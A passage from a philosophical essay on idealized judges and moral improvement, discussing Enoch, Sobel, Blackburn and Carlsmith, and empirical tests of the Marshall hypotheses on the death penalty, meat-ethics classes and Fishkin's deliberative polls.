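Dropping the test would not be safe either. In a reversed example, the actual man is gay and content. After trying a heterosexual relationship, his informed self becomes disgusted by homosexuality and wants him to start changing his desires. Shemmer's test blocks this advice because nobody could verify that the informed self's delight and disgust match feelings the actual man has had. But it also blocks advice that might improve the bigot's life, and we can tell the two cases apart only by using a view about which life is better. Of the three repairs, requiring acceptance prevents alienation best, but it gives up much of the correction that made the epistemic intuition attractive.

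### Mattering now or mattering later

Hawkins avoids part of this conflict by asking when a good has to matter to someone. She distinguishes realized goods, which already add value to a person's life, from goods that are still only possible. While a realized good is benefiting a person who is aware of it, she must respond to it positively or have an ongoing positive attitude towards it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true at that time that she would respond positively if she knew. Writing does not meet this condition for Samia.

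Something can be good for a person even if the prospect of it doesn't motivate her. In one example, Miserable Martha is an artist whose bouts of depression seem to improve her work. A drug would end the depression and make new relationships and achievements possible, but it would also alter her personality and make her art worse. Suppose life with the drug would be the best one open to her. Martha could know exactly what that life would contain and still not want it, because she can't identify with the person who would live it. Hawkins concludes that taking the drug is still her best choice. People may not want to pursue what is good for them, but they will respond positively to it if they get it.

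This is more plausible than requiring advance approval, because education and recovery from illness often benefit people in ways they could not appreciate beforehand. It also undermines the advice that the teacher should die. Hawkins holds that the best choice leads towards the life with the most net value. If the teacher's friendships and work are goods, a future that contains them can be better than death, even if a horrified advisor would prefer death.

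Hawkins holds that a positive response is necessary for a realized good but not sufficient, so it is no objection to this view that people may come to like whichever life they end up with. But a theorist then needs some other account of which responses reveal a benefit, and Hawkins does not think an ideal advisor can supply it.

### When a community's descendants condemn it

Suppose a community's great-grandchildren, if they were fully informed and reflected carefully, would condemn something the community holds dear. Their verdict is even less likely than an ideal advisor's to matter to the people it judges. The advisor is supposed to be the person herself and to imagine taking her place, whereas the descendants are other people who will not live the way of life they reject.

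Many people care what their descendants would think of them. But a devout village might respect only the descendants who had kept the faith, and see the approval of the others as a sign of corruption. This is Hawkins's problem about authoritative conditions on a larger scale, made harder because villagers can disagree about which descendants to trust.

In some cases, members could still reach the verdict by steps they accept. Suppose the elders of a village defend caning because they want children to become honest, self-controlled adults. They visit a neighbouring school that has given up the cane and find its pupils no less honest than their own. Former pupils tell them that fear taught them to lie. The elders then read the research and notice how little evidence supports their view. They can accept each step because of what they already care about, and they would end up agreeing with their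 descendants. This village already has a reason to change before anyone takes the first step, just as the man with the petrol already has a reason to put down his glass before he smells it.

It isn't enough that people would accept each step at the time, because a village could slide into cruelty the same way, with each generation getting used to slightly harsher beatings than the last. The elders could recognize the justification for their steps from the start, because those steps correct mistaken beliefs about how to raise honest children, while the slide into cruelty only changes what people are used to.

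Suppose everyone in another village takes turns keeping watch over the dead for nine nights. No one believes that this helps the dead, and no one is forced to attend. The villagers' idealized descendants have experienced many other ways of mourning and find the vigil morbid and wasteful. They know of no fact that would change the villagers' minds. They no longer respond to death as the villagers do, and no series of steps that the villagers could accept would lead to that verdict.

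It is hard to see what reason this second village has to give up its vigil. On the evidential reading, the descendants may have noticed something the villagers are missing, but unless someone can say what it is, the villagers have little reason to trust them. On the constitutive reading, a villager can ask why the descendants' reaction should count for more than her own. Her question is close to David Enoch's challenge to justify the choice of idealizing conditions.

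By obeying the verdict and giving up the vigil, the villagers could also lose their shared way of grieving, for a benefit they might never feel. Railton (1984) observes that alienation is not always bad on balance, and that how troubling it is depends on what is lost. On Hawkins's view, giving up the vigil could still be good for the villagers if they would come to value mourning differently, but the descendants' disapproval does not show that they would.

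A third village is harder to judge. Its elders cane children because they believe that a child who has done wrong must suffer pain for it, and that only this suffering restores the child to the community. No study of children's behaviour would change their minds, since they don't cane children to improve them. The verdict against caning is as alien to these elders as the verdict against the vigil is to the mourners.

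But other villagers, such as a nine-year-old waiting for the cane and some of the mothers, may already want what the descendants would recommend. Even if every child had learned to believe in the debt, the pain would still give each of them a reason to want the practice to end. The requirement that value must be able to matter to the valuer concerns what is good for a person, so it applies to the children's good as well as the elders'. It does not make the wrongness of hurting someone else depend on whether the elders care. Because the elders are indifferent, the verdict may give them no motive to stop, and reformers may have to rely on law or on pressure from other villagers.

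## What justifies the choice of idealizing conditions?

The villager wants to know why her descendants' reaction to the vigil should count for more than her own, and so what makes their conditions better than hers. David Enoch raised a similar question in *Why Idealize?* (2005) about theories that explain value or rightness by somebody's responses, but rarely by the responses people actually have.

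### Enoch's watch

Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge her watch's battery or clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and these steps make the watch more reliable. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be as accurate as any other, and she would not have that reason to clean it.

Most people would trust a calm, well-informed judge of school discipline over an angry and ignorant one. The natural explanation is that calm and information help her detect something that doesn't depend on her response, such as the wrongness of caning. Defenders of the evidential reading can accept this explanation, but defenders of the constitutive reading can't, because they think a ban on caning is better only because of the judge's response. They need another reason to prefer the calm judge.

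One of the three justifications Enoch considers is that theories with idealized judges give more plausible answers than theories without them. He thinks this is ad hoc, since one could construct many theories to fit the same answers, and a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another, which Lewis offered, is that people who are unsure whether something is good already try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they implicitly believe in independent facts about value, even if that belief is false.

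Third, a theorist can offer the idealization as a reform, admitting that ordinary talk of value assumes independent facts and proposing a replacement that doesn't. Enoch concedes that his argument leaves this option open, and concludes that probably only revisionary theories can justify their idealizing conditions. This is a large concession, because Brandt openly offered his definition as a reform, and Sobel counts Lewis and Railton among those who had similar aims.

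### Wanting the thing as it really is

Sobel offers a reason that Enoch did not consider. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible. She wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, and she would not want the real one if she pictured it accurately. Sobel calls informed desires "more genuinely for their object". If a person's desires determine what is good for her, that gives a theorist a reason to prefer desires that respond to what their objects are really like.

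This defence relies on an independent fact about what the marriage would be like, but that is not a fact about value. Sobel's careful ice-cream tester can choose every precaution without an opinion about which flavour someone should prefer. Sobel also doubts that theorists design their judges to get the answers they want. If, as critics often complain, nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, she would be a poor choice of judge for a theorist trying to secure a particular verdict.

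Enoch also argued that these theorists should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to connect with the person as she is. Sobel replies that actual desires don't secure that connection. A young teacher who feels an urge to hit a pupil is alienated from a desire she has, while a visitor who asks local people to recommend a restaurant doesn't feel threatened by the desires their answers will give her.

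Sobel admits that his reason weakens if the conditions cannot provide an accurate picture of every option, as his own earlier objections to full information suggest. His defence also justifies only the conditions concerning information and imagination. If a father knows exactly what caning is like for his son and still wants it, he wants caning as it really is, and Sobel's argument gives no reason to discount his desire for being angry or partial. Enoch rejected the defence in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

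Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that both sides of the dispute had overlooked how many purposes idealization can serve in a subjectivist theory, on which a person's good depends on her own attitudes. He holds that the central commitment of subjectivism requires theorists to idealize those attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. In the teacher's case, idealization could serve two purposes. A theorist might imagine her in a calm hour to find out what she already cares about, which her tiredness hides, or imagine her with new experiences to find out what she would come to care about. Enoch's demand for a reason seems easier to meet for the calm hour, because the theorist is only identifying attitudes that are already authoritative under subjectivism.

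### Judges for different problems

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, sees no way to extend Sobel's defence to moral value. His own defence goes back to Hume and Smith. People who act on their immediate responses end up with what they themselves regard as trouble, such as ill health, garish wallpaper, broken marriages and distrustful communities. So they learn to step back from those responses and to defer to people with certain traits. He counts a perspective as ideal if taking it up is the most reliable way to avoid such trouble. This definition doesn't assume any independent facts about value.

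For Kauppinen, the best judge depends on the purpose of the evaluation. He suggests that moral evaluation serves to prevent conflict between people with competing goals, and so to satisfy more of their desires, whatever those are. The best judge for this purpose is an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator with otherwise normal emotions. Questions about one's own long-term interests call for an ideal advisor, and questions of taste for an experienced critic. In his example, a pop star called Lady Giga dresses brilliantly but is mean to her assistants. A good critic would endorse admiring her and an impartial spectator would not, and neither would be mistaken.

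This answers more of Enoch's challenge than Sobel does, because it gives a reason for impartiality. It works less well where one side can suppress the conflict. If pupils are too frightened to complain, the headmaster has no problem by his own standards. Kauppinen requires a solution to be robust, meaning that its success doesn't depend on unusual circumstances. Frightening pupils into silence might fail this test, since they may grow up angry. But adults have kept children quiet through fear for centuries, so this is not unusual. A theorist can insist that the pupils' frustrated desires are a problem even if they trouble nobody with power, but that already assumes those desires have moral weight.

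### The realist's answer and its price

A moral realist can accept everything Enoch says and still keep the test under the evidential reading. Anger and self-interest make people misjudge who started a fight or how badly someone was hurt, so she can expect them to distort moral judgement as well. She can treat the list of conditions as provisional and drop omniscience if it turns out to make judges callous.

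The drawback is that the test no longer explains what improvement is. A good watch that reads noon gives us reason to believe that it is noon, but it doesn't explain what noon is. Similarly, an informed judge's approval gives us reason to believe that the ban on caning is an improvement, but something else must make it one, such as the children's pain or their rights. The realist has to explain separately what makes a change an improvement, and defend that explanation against people who find independent moral facts mysterious.

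The realist also has to show that her judges are reliable. She can check their moral verdicts only against other moral judgements, whereas the owner of a watch can check it against a clock or the position of the sun. If she trusts informed judges because they condemn caning, she has already assumed that caning is wrong, which is what she wanted them to settle.

### Four conditions and one ban

Firth's list of traits contains no words like "wrong" or "cruel", so his definition is not openly circular. But a theorist still has to decide what each condition requires. We can vary the conditions one at a time for an observer judging a society that stops teachers from beating pupils.

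"Normal" could mean average. If most adults in 1900 felt that a disobedient child deserved pain, an observer with the average feelings of that time could know every fact about caning and still judge a ban on it to be a decline, while an observer with the average feelings of their great-grandchildren would judge it to be an improvement. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would make the verdict depend on how many people lived in each century. "Normal" could also mean healthy, but then someone has to decide which feelings about punishment are healthy, and the headmaster and his critics will disagree.

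The choice of "relevant" facts matters in a similar way. Suppose the woman who led the campaign against the cane turns out to have stolen from a charity. If a fact is relevant whenever knowing it would change the judge's reaction, the theft may well be relevant, because many normal people would turn against her cause when they heard about it. A judge who knew about the theft might then oppose a ban they would otherwise support. Most of us would sensibly exclude the theft because a campaigner's character doesn't affect whether children should be beaten, but this relies on a view about what counts as a reason for a moral code. Giving the judge every fact avoids the selection, but then the judge may react to the theft.

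A theorist who asks for "vivid" imagination has to say how the judge should divide her attention. Suppose a boy's caning lasts two minutes and is supposed to give eighty-nine other pupils a slightly quieter year. If the judge spends equal time picturing each person, the boy's terror takes up one-ninetieth of the exercise, and she might favour the cane. If she pictures the most intense moments most fully, his terror takes up most of it, and she might favour a ban. Choosing between these methods resembles taking a side in an old moral disagreement about whether many small benefits can outweigh serious harm to one person.

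"Impartial" sounds like the safest of the four conditions, but it can be interpreted in two ways. On one interpretation, the judge gives the same weight to everyone's pain, so the insolent boy's pain counts as much as the pain of the quiet girl he torments. This judge would probably favour the ban unless caning did a lot of good. On the other, the judge treats like cases alike, and guilt can make two cases unlike. He would insist that the mayor's son get the same number of strokes as anyone else, but he could regard pain that a child deserves as no loss at all. Someone who believes in desert will object to the first judge as he did to Campbell's benevolent observer.

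Many changes of value would get the same verdict under all of these variations. If a society stopped beating children for being left-handed, for example, almost any informed judge would approve. The variations affect the verdict mainly where people already disagree for moral reasons, and there the theorist, by choosing the conditions, can largely decide the question that the judge was supposed to decide.

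### Adjusting the conditions to the verdicts

Theorists can reply that they can justify the conditions by starting with a rough list, seeing what verdicts it produces, and revising the list or their own opinions until the verdicts and opinions agree. John Rawls called the result of this mutual adjustment of principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. For example, a theorist might drop the condition that the judge be "normal", in the sense of "average for the time", because such a judge could approve of slavery in a slave-owning society. But she might keep the condition that the judge be informed, even though it overturns her own belief that caning improved her sons.

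Enoch's complaint about fitting a theory to the right answers seems to apply here too. But a theorist using reflective equilibrium also relies on general beliefs about good judges that don't depend on the disputed case. People remove jurors who are related to the accused, and most would do so whether or not they thought him guilty. A condition with this kind of support has more in its favor than the fact that it leads observers to condemn the cane.

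The theorist still has to decide how much weight to give simple principles and how much to give firm judgements about cases. A realist can choose whichever balance is more likely to lead to the truth. On the constitutive reading, the finished procedure determines the truth, so the theorist can't use the truth to choose the balance. People who start with different judgements, as the grandmother and her granddaughter do, may also end up with different idealizing conditions, and therefore with judges who disagree.

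Reflective equilibrium is still a reasonable way to choose the idealizing conditions, and possibly the only one. But a judge chosen this way can't be neutral between old values and new, because the theorist chose him partly by her own values. The judge can still extend the theorist's confident judgements to cases she is unsure about, and expose her inconsistencies.

### Improvement by one's own lights

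Simon Blackburn accepts that people use their own values to decide what counts as a better judge. As an expressivist, he thinks moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing independent facts. He is also a quasi-realist, because he tries to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error. He has to explain, for example, how someone can sincerely say, "Caning is wrong, but I might be mistaken."

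His explanation uses the idea of an improved sensibility. The speaker suspects that she might abandon her view if she became better informed, more sympathetic or more mature. When she calls these changes improvements, she expresses more of her own attitudes, so she does not need a neutral defence of the conditions. She can still doubt any particular opinion by asking whether she would hold it under those conditions.

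In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan agrees that this explains many of our worries about moral error, but argues that it fails for fundamental error. A belief is stable if the believer would keep it through any change she would consider an improvement, and a fundamental error is a stable belief that is wrong. Suppose a grandfather has a stable belief that disobedient children deserve pain. His granddaughter can call this a fundamental error because she rejects both his belief and his idea of what counts as an improvement.

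She can't say the same about herself. On Blackburn's account, to think that her own belief might be wrong is to think that some improvement would make her give it up. If her belief is stable, no such improvement exists, so she must conclude that her grandfather can be fundamentally wrong but she can't. If a society judged its own past this way, each generation would be able to find fundamental errors in every generation except itself.

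Several philosophers have tried to remove the asymmetry. One reply is that Egan confuses what an improvement *would* do with what it *could* do. The granddaughter may be confident that no improvement would change her mind and still admit that one could. Another reply is that some fundamental disagreements between reasonable outlooks have no determinate answer, in which case she isn't entitled to say that her grandfather is wrong and she is right. This removes the asymmetry, but she can no longer claim that the new code is definitely better.

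*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats the charge of smugness as a moral one, and tries to weaken it by examining what is bad about smugness and what the corresponding virtue requires. A granddaughter who listens to her grandfather, looks for her own mistakes and remembers how sure he was does not seem smug in the ordinary sense. This makes the asymmetry less objectionable, but it doesn't explain how her most basic belief could be false. Some critics conclude that expressivists must accept that nobody can coherently think their own fundamental moral beliefs might be mistaken.

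### Who gives an ideal self its authority?

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. This had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard, because someone has to choose the idealizing procedure and he found problems with each of three ways to do so.

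A theorist could choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since a fully informed self has nothing left to learn from the world. But if the facts a person knows now don't tell her which of two conflicting values to give up, a complete set of facts may not either. Her informed self may also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform a computation he can't explain, except to say that it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. The actual Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. Information alone does not settle whether his galaxy-sized self has discovered something precious or lost touch with what he cares about.

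The theorist could instead use the procedure that the person favours. But people are often as confused about procedures as about anything else, and this approach would treat their opinions about procedures as infallible while leaving all their other opinions open to correction. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that it would convert her has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. She may reasonably reject a procedure that includes the novel because she dislikes the result.

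The remaining option is to idealize a person by the procedure that her idealized self would favour. This is circular unless the theorist has already said how to idealize her. Nor does the idealized self's approval of the procedure that produced her justify that procedure, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may believe that the brainwashing showed him what matters.

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are candidate advisors, and that they have authority over a person's values only if she gives it to them. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self, along with the parts of his character that would lead to it. He thinks such choices partly create a person's values instead of discovering them, and compares this view to existentialism, though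 he admits he has not fully worked it out.

He doesn't think all choices are equally good. People can still be wrong about how to get what they value, and if none of someone's plausible ideal selves would torture cats, torturing cats would be a mistake for that person. His view gives the actual person more freedom than the 2022 proposal that she choose among her ideal selves, because she can reject all of them. The headmaster could decide to keep using the cane even after learning that his informed self would give it up.

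Carlsmith asks what a person should value by their own standards, so the headmaster's refusal doesn't settle whether he may beat anyone. A whole society would also have to decide whose choice of advisor counts, and the nine-year-olds, who have the most to lose, would probably have little say.

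## What people conclude when they are informed: experiments and deliberative polls

Researchers can't observe ideal advisors or ideal conversations, but they can give actual people more information, or more time to discuss it, and see whether their opinions change. The participants never come close to full information, so the results can't settle what an idealized judge would conclude, but they are still useful evidence. A theorist who predicts that informed people would reject a practice should worry if people who learn about it keep approving of it.

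### Justice Marshall's prediction

The most thoroughly tested prediction of this kind concerns the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1972) joined a majority of the United States Supreme Court in striking down Georgia's system of capital punishment. The Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the Court had said in an earlier case that the phrase takes its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". Marshall thought Americans knew too little about the death penalty for him to judge those standards by ordinary opinion polls, so he asked what people would think if they were fully informed about its purposes and drawbacks. He concluded that they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".

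Over the next four years, 35 states passed new death penalty laws, and the Court then upheld the penalty in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). In his dissent, Marshall admitted that the new laws had a significant bearing on whether Americans found the penalty acceptable, but he did not consider them conclusive because the public that supported them was uninformed. He also argued that, regardless of public opinion, the penalty is excessive because life imprisonment would serve the same legitimate purposes.

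Researchers later divided Marshall's prediction into three claims, known as the Marshall hypotheses:

- Americans know little about the death penalty.
- If they were fully informed about it, they would generally oppose it.
- Information will have little effect on people who support it mainly as retribution.

The third claim makes an exception for people like the headmaster who thinks an insolent child deserves to suffer. Marshall thought the law should disregard this attitude, because he held that the Eighth Amendment forbids retribution for its own sake. His standard therefore combined a condition about information with a moral one, much as Harsanyi's did when he excluded sadistic preferences. Experiments can test how information affects people's views, but not whether Marshall was right to disregard retribution.

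The relevant facts were also in dispute. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1967 might have saved eight lives. Marshall replied that all the support for this estimate disappeared when critics removed the five most recent years from Ehrlich's data. That was a good reason to distrust the estimate. Someone who had read only Ehrlich and someone who had read only his critics would both have become better informed, but they might have drawn opposite conclusions about executions.

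### Essays and university courses

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test, with 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after reading short essays that together covered deterrence, how often released murderers kill again, how American courts had used the death penalty, and what an execution is like physically and psychologically. A control group read about something else. The participants knew little at the start, and those who cared most about retribution were the least likely to change their minds. Marshall cited the study in his dissent as confirmation of his view.

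The experiment was a weak test of what fully informed people would think. The essays did not discuss the cost of executions or the risk of killing an innocent person, which Marshall had considered important, and participants had no time to reflect before answering again. In 2001 Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke tried a similar method with 730 students in Michigan. Support for the death penalty tended to fall in both experiments, but the drop was statistically significant only among students who read Lambert and Clarke's essay on the execution of innocent people.

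The criminologist Robert Bohm gave people much more information by teaching a university course in Alabama on the death penalty. His students learned about its history, the Supreme Court cases, methods of execution, deterrence, cost, racial discrimination, wrongful convictions, and religious and retributive arguments. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (1991), Bohm, Clark and Aveni compared students who took the course with students who did not. They found support for all three of Marshall's claims, with the qualification that opinions changed mainly in response to information about racial discrimination and wrongful convictions. In a related 1994 study, students tended to keep their beliefs about deterrence even after learning how little evidence supports it.

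In another version of the course, Bohm had students state their position publicly at the start of every class, and support for the death penalty did not fall. Perhaps students were unwilling to contradict what they had said in front of their classmates. If so, the public commitment hid or prevented a change that the information alone would have produced.

Bohm's own opinion may also have influenced the students. He told them at the start that he opposed the death penalty. He presented both sides and argued against whatever view a student expressed, but he was also grading them. The students had also chosen the course themselves, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject or unusually willing to reconsider.

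### Did the changes last?

Bohm stayed in touch with 120 students who had taken the course in 1988 or 1989. Of these, 106 returned a questionnaire in late 1990, and 69 returned another in late 1999. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, report that on two general questions about the death penalty, support fell significantly during the course, returned to its original level within two or three years, and was slightly higher again after more than ten. Answers to questions about students' personal involvement did not change significantly at any point. Bohm and Vogel conclude that the results give little support to the belief that an informed public would generally oppose the death penalty.

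The rebound has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for Marshall. The students may have forgotten most of what they learned. In that case, they were no longer informed by 1990, and their opinion at the end of the course would be the better guide to what informed people think. Or they may have moved towards their teacher's opinion during the course and moved back afterwards. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to remind some former students of the facts, without involving the original teacher, and see whether their support fell again.

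Later tests have had mixed results. Lee (2007), in *Death Penalty Knowledge, Opinion, And Revenge*, compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. The students began with little knowledge, as Marshall predicted, but learning more did not reduce their support for the death penalty. This was true even of supporters who scored low on an index of retributiveness, whom Marshall would have expected to change their minds. *Can information change public opinion*, another study of a university course, found that students who learned more tended to move in the direction Marshall predicted, but that retributive students were no more resistant than the others. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, found qualified support for Marshall's second claim in a study of 122 students.

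Most of these participants were students, and many were studying criminal justice, so the results may not apply to the general public. The results make it hard to believe that ignorance explains most support for the death penalty, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that some supporters would change their minds if they knew about wrongful convictions.

### Whose information?

Researchers who inform people have to choose which facts to give them. Most tests of Marshall's claims used material that he thought would turn people against the death penalty. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, did not assume a single objective set of facts, and were as interested in opponents of the penalty as in supporters. They gave 187 undergraduates one-sided information. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change. If that result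 held generally, we could choose different facts and predict the opposite of what Marshall predicted.

It is also unclear what kind of fact should count. In *Capital Punishment in the Era of Globalization*, Lachappelle gave 216 students in California information about the death penalty in an international context, and their support for it fell. A student could treat other countries' laws as evidence that a society can do without executions. She might also just dislike her country differing from those she admires. Brandt would have allowed the first influence and excluded the second as an appeal to prestige, but they would look the same on a questionnaire.

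Even balanced information may not bring people together. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about deterrence. Each side found the studies that supported its own view more convincing, and the two sides reported moving further apart. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock used larger samples and random assignment, and found that people generally moved in the direction of the evidence they saw, whatever they had believed before. The earlier result therefore does not show that facts usually backfire. But two people who start far apart can both move in the direction of the evidence and still end up far apart.

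### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested how studying a moral argument affects what students say and do. In an experiment published in 2020, they assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, charitable giving. Students read an article on their topic, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. On a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

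Students may tell a philosophy teacher what they think he wants to hear, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group included meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% for students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% for the control group. The researchers also gave students food vouchers, but few students used them, and the researchers detected no effect in the voucher data.

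The same philosophers published a follow-up in 2021 with 730 students in three classes. This time everyone read James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, and half also watched an advocacy film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after it. The film made no detectable difference to opinion, which is surprising if people mainly need a more vivid picture of what animals go through to change their minds. The film may have affected what students bought.

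The researchers compared the purchases of 113 of these students with those of 226 who had not had the lesson. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% in the first group and did not change in the second. The students were not randomly assigned to these groups, so this is weaker evidence than the first experiment, but the reduction was about the same size.

Andrew Jalil and colleagues found evidence that such changes can last. They randomly assigned some students at an American college to hear a talk about how eating meat affects health and the climate, and tracked students' meals in the campus dining halls. Those assigned to the talk ate less meat than the others, and the difference showed no sign of disappearing over three years. Encouragingly, the effect lasted longer than the changes among Bohm's students. But the talk gave students reasons to protect their own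 health as well as the climate, so the result doesn't show that their moral views changed.

In the philosophy classes, instruction changed many students' minds without producing agreement. More than half of the first group and 46% of the follow-up group still did not agree that factory-farmed meat is unethical. The students had also read an argument for only one conclusion. A researcher could assign some classes an equally skilful defence of eating meat, to test whether people move towards vegetarianism because they are better informed or just adopt the view of whatever article they have read. If each article persuaded its own readers, we would learn that moral arguments can influence people, but little about which opinion an informed judge would hold.

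### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed a method in the 1980s that was meant to avoid one-sided instruction. He called it a deliberative poll. Suppose a country wants to know what its citizens would think about caning in schools if they considered it properly. A deliberative poll would have five steps:

1. Researchers choose a random sample of a few hundred people and ask for their opinions on specific proposals, such as "Head teachers should be allowed to cane pupils for violence."
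2. Participants receive a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. People with opposing views have checked it for balance.
3. The participants meet, often for a weekend, and the researchers assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator keeps each discussion going and gives everyone a chance to speak.
4. The groups prepare questions and put them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
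5. The participants answer the original questions again, in private. Nobody asks a group to reach a consensus.

The researchers then compare the two sets of answers. In a good design, they also survey people who did not attend, in case a news story changed everyone's opinion in the meantime.

A deliberative poll is meant to show the considered judgement of the public. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that this assumes the sample resembles the population in its attitudes as well as its demographics. They stress that the result describes a hypothetical public. The actual citizens did not read the briefing or attend the discussions, and may be surprised by the views attributed to them.

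This makes the deliberative poll a practical approximation to an idealized group. It is much less demanding than Kitcher's ideal conversation, because participants need not care about one another's wishes and the sample can leave out many affected people. The poll on caning, for example, would normally include only adults.

### America in One Room

In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought a sample of registered American voters to a hotel near Dallas for America in One Room, a long weekend of discussions about immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports 523 participants. They answered the same questions before and after the event, as did a control group of more than 800 people who did not attend.

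Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them. Before the weekend, roughly four in five Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States. Afterwards, only about two in five did. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals. Their support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from more than four in five to about three in five, and they lost much of their enthusiasm for a government bond for every newborn child. The two sides also came to like each other more, with the average rating that each party's supporters gave the other side rising by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

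The control group did not show comparable changes, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the results. The comparison does less to rule out the possibility that people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers are more open to changing their minds than people who only answer a survey.

Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later. In a 2024 paper they reported that the participants differed from the control group both in how they intended to vote in the 2020 presidential election and in how they voted. They attributed the difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. Bohm asked his students a different question, and lasting engagement is not evidence that the participants' considered opinions lasted. A participant might follow politics more closely for years and still return to her original opinion about immigration.

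### What the critics say

A briefing can be unfair even if everything in it is true. Someone must decide which arguments are important enough to include and which experts deserve a place on the panel. Fishkin relies on advisers with opposing views to catch omissions, which is better than having a teacher with a known opinion choose the reading list. But the advisers usually represent established political positions. In a country where both main parties supported caning, the advisers might not think to ask former pupils about it. Hewitt and colleagues, who defend deliberative polls as a standard, concede that no one can choose the material from a "view from nowhere".

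Revel and Pénigaud similarly point out that participants can reconsider their answers but normally have to choose among the proposals that the researchers wrote. If the questions are about whether teachers or only head teachers may use the cane, the percentages can't show that most participants would prefer smaller classes and no cane at all, even if they say so in discussion.

Other critics worry about pressure within the group. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Each group came from one city, so most people were talking to others who already agreed with them. The groups in Boulder became more liberal, and most of those in Colorado Springs became more conservative.

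Fishkin replies that he designed deliberative polls to prevent this. Random assignment mixes people with different views, moderators stop anyone from dominating, the briefing contains both sides, and private questionnaires allow people to disagree with their group. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for effects of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They found little sign that groups routinely became uniform, moved to extremes or adopted the opinions of their more privileged members. This is good evidence that such discussions don't usually just produce conformity, but it does not rule out a subtler influence that pushes every group in the same direction, such as a wish to appear reasonable to strangers.

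A random sample of people entitled to vote on a practice may also leave out the people it hurts, and moderators can't fix that. Only registered voters attended America in One Room, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the discussions about them. Republican participants moved towards a more generous policy anyway, but nobody was there to report what deportation is like. The same objection applies to a poll on caning that includes no pupils.

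A more basic limit on using deliberative polls to judge moral change is that most of them deal with policy. Someone can stop supporting a $15 minimum wage because she has learned that it might eliminate jobs in poor areas, while caring about low-paid workers as much as ever. The immigration questions come closer to a moral disagreement, but participants may have changed their answers because they learned how immigration law works. Hewitt and colleagues also note that deliberative polls can reduce polarization on complex policy matters, which they distinguish from questions where people's answers mainly express their identity.

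Other forms of citizen deliberation have dealt with openly moral questions. In 2016 and 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people considered Ireland's constitutional restrictions on abortion. After hearing experts and advocates over several weekends, 64% of the voting members recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, about two-thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban, which suggests that the assembly's verdict was not alien to the people it concerned. But the assembly lacked the matched before-and-after surveys of a deliberative poll, so we know less about how much its members' opinions changed.

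Finally, a weekend is a short time to deliberate. Luskin and his co-authors do not claim that participants reach the opinions they would have with unlimited information and reflection. They think deliberation brings people closer to those opinions. This is a reasonable hope, and participants do learn measurable amounts about the subjects they discuss. But as the example of the misleading newspaper report showed, a person who learns more can also move away from the opinion she would hold if she knew everything. Researchers can't measure how far participants are from their fully informed opinions, because nobody knows what those opinions would be. They can check whether opinions settle when people deliberate for longer, and whether separate samples with different briefings reach the same opinions. If both happen, the case for treating the results as an estimate of informed opinion becomes much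 stronger.

### Comparing language models with deliberative polls

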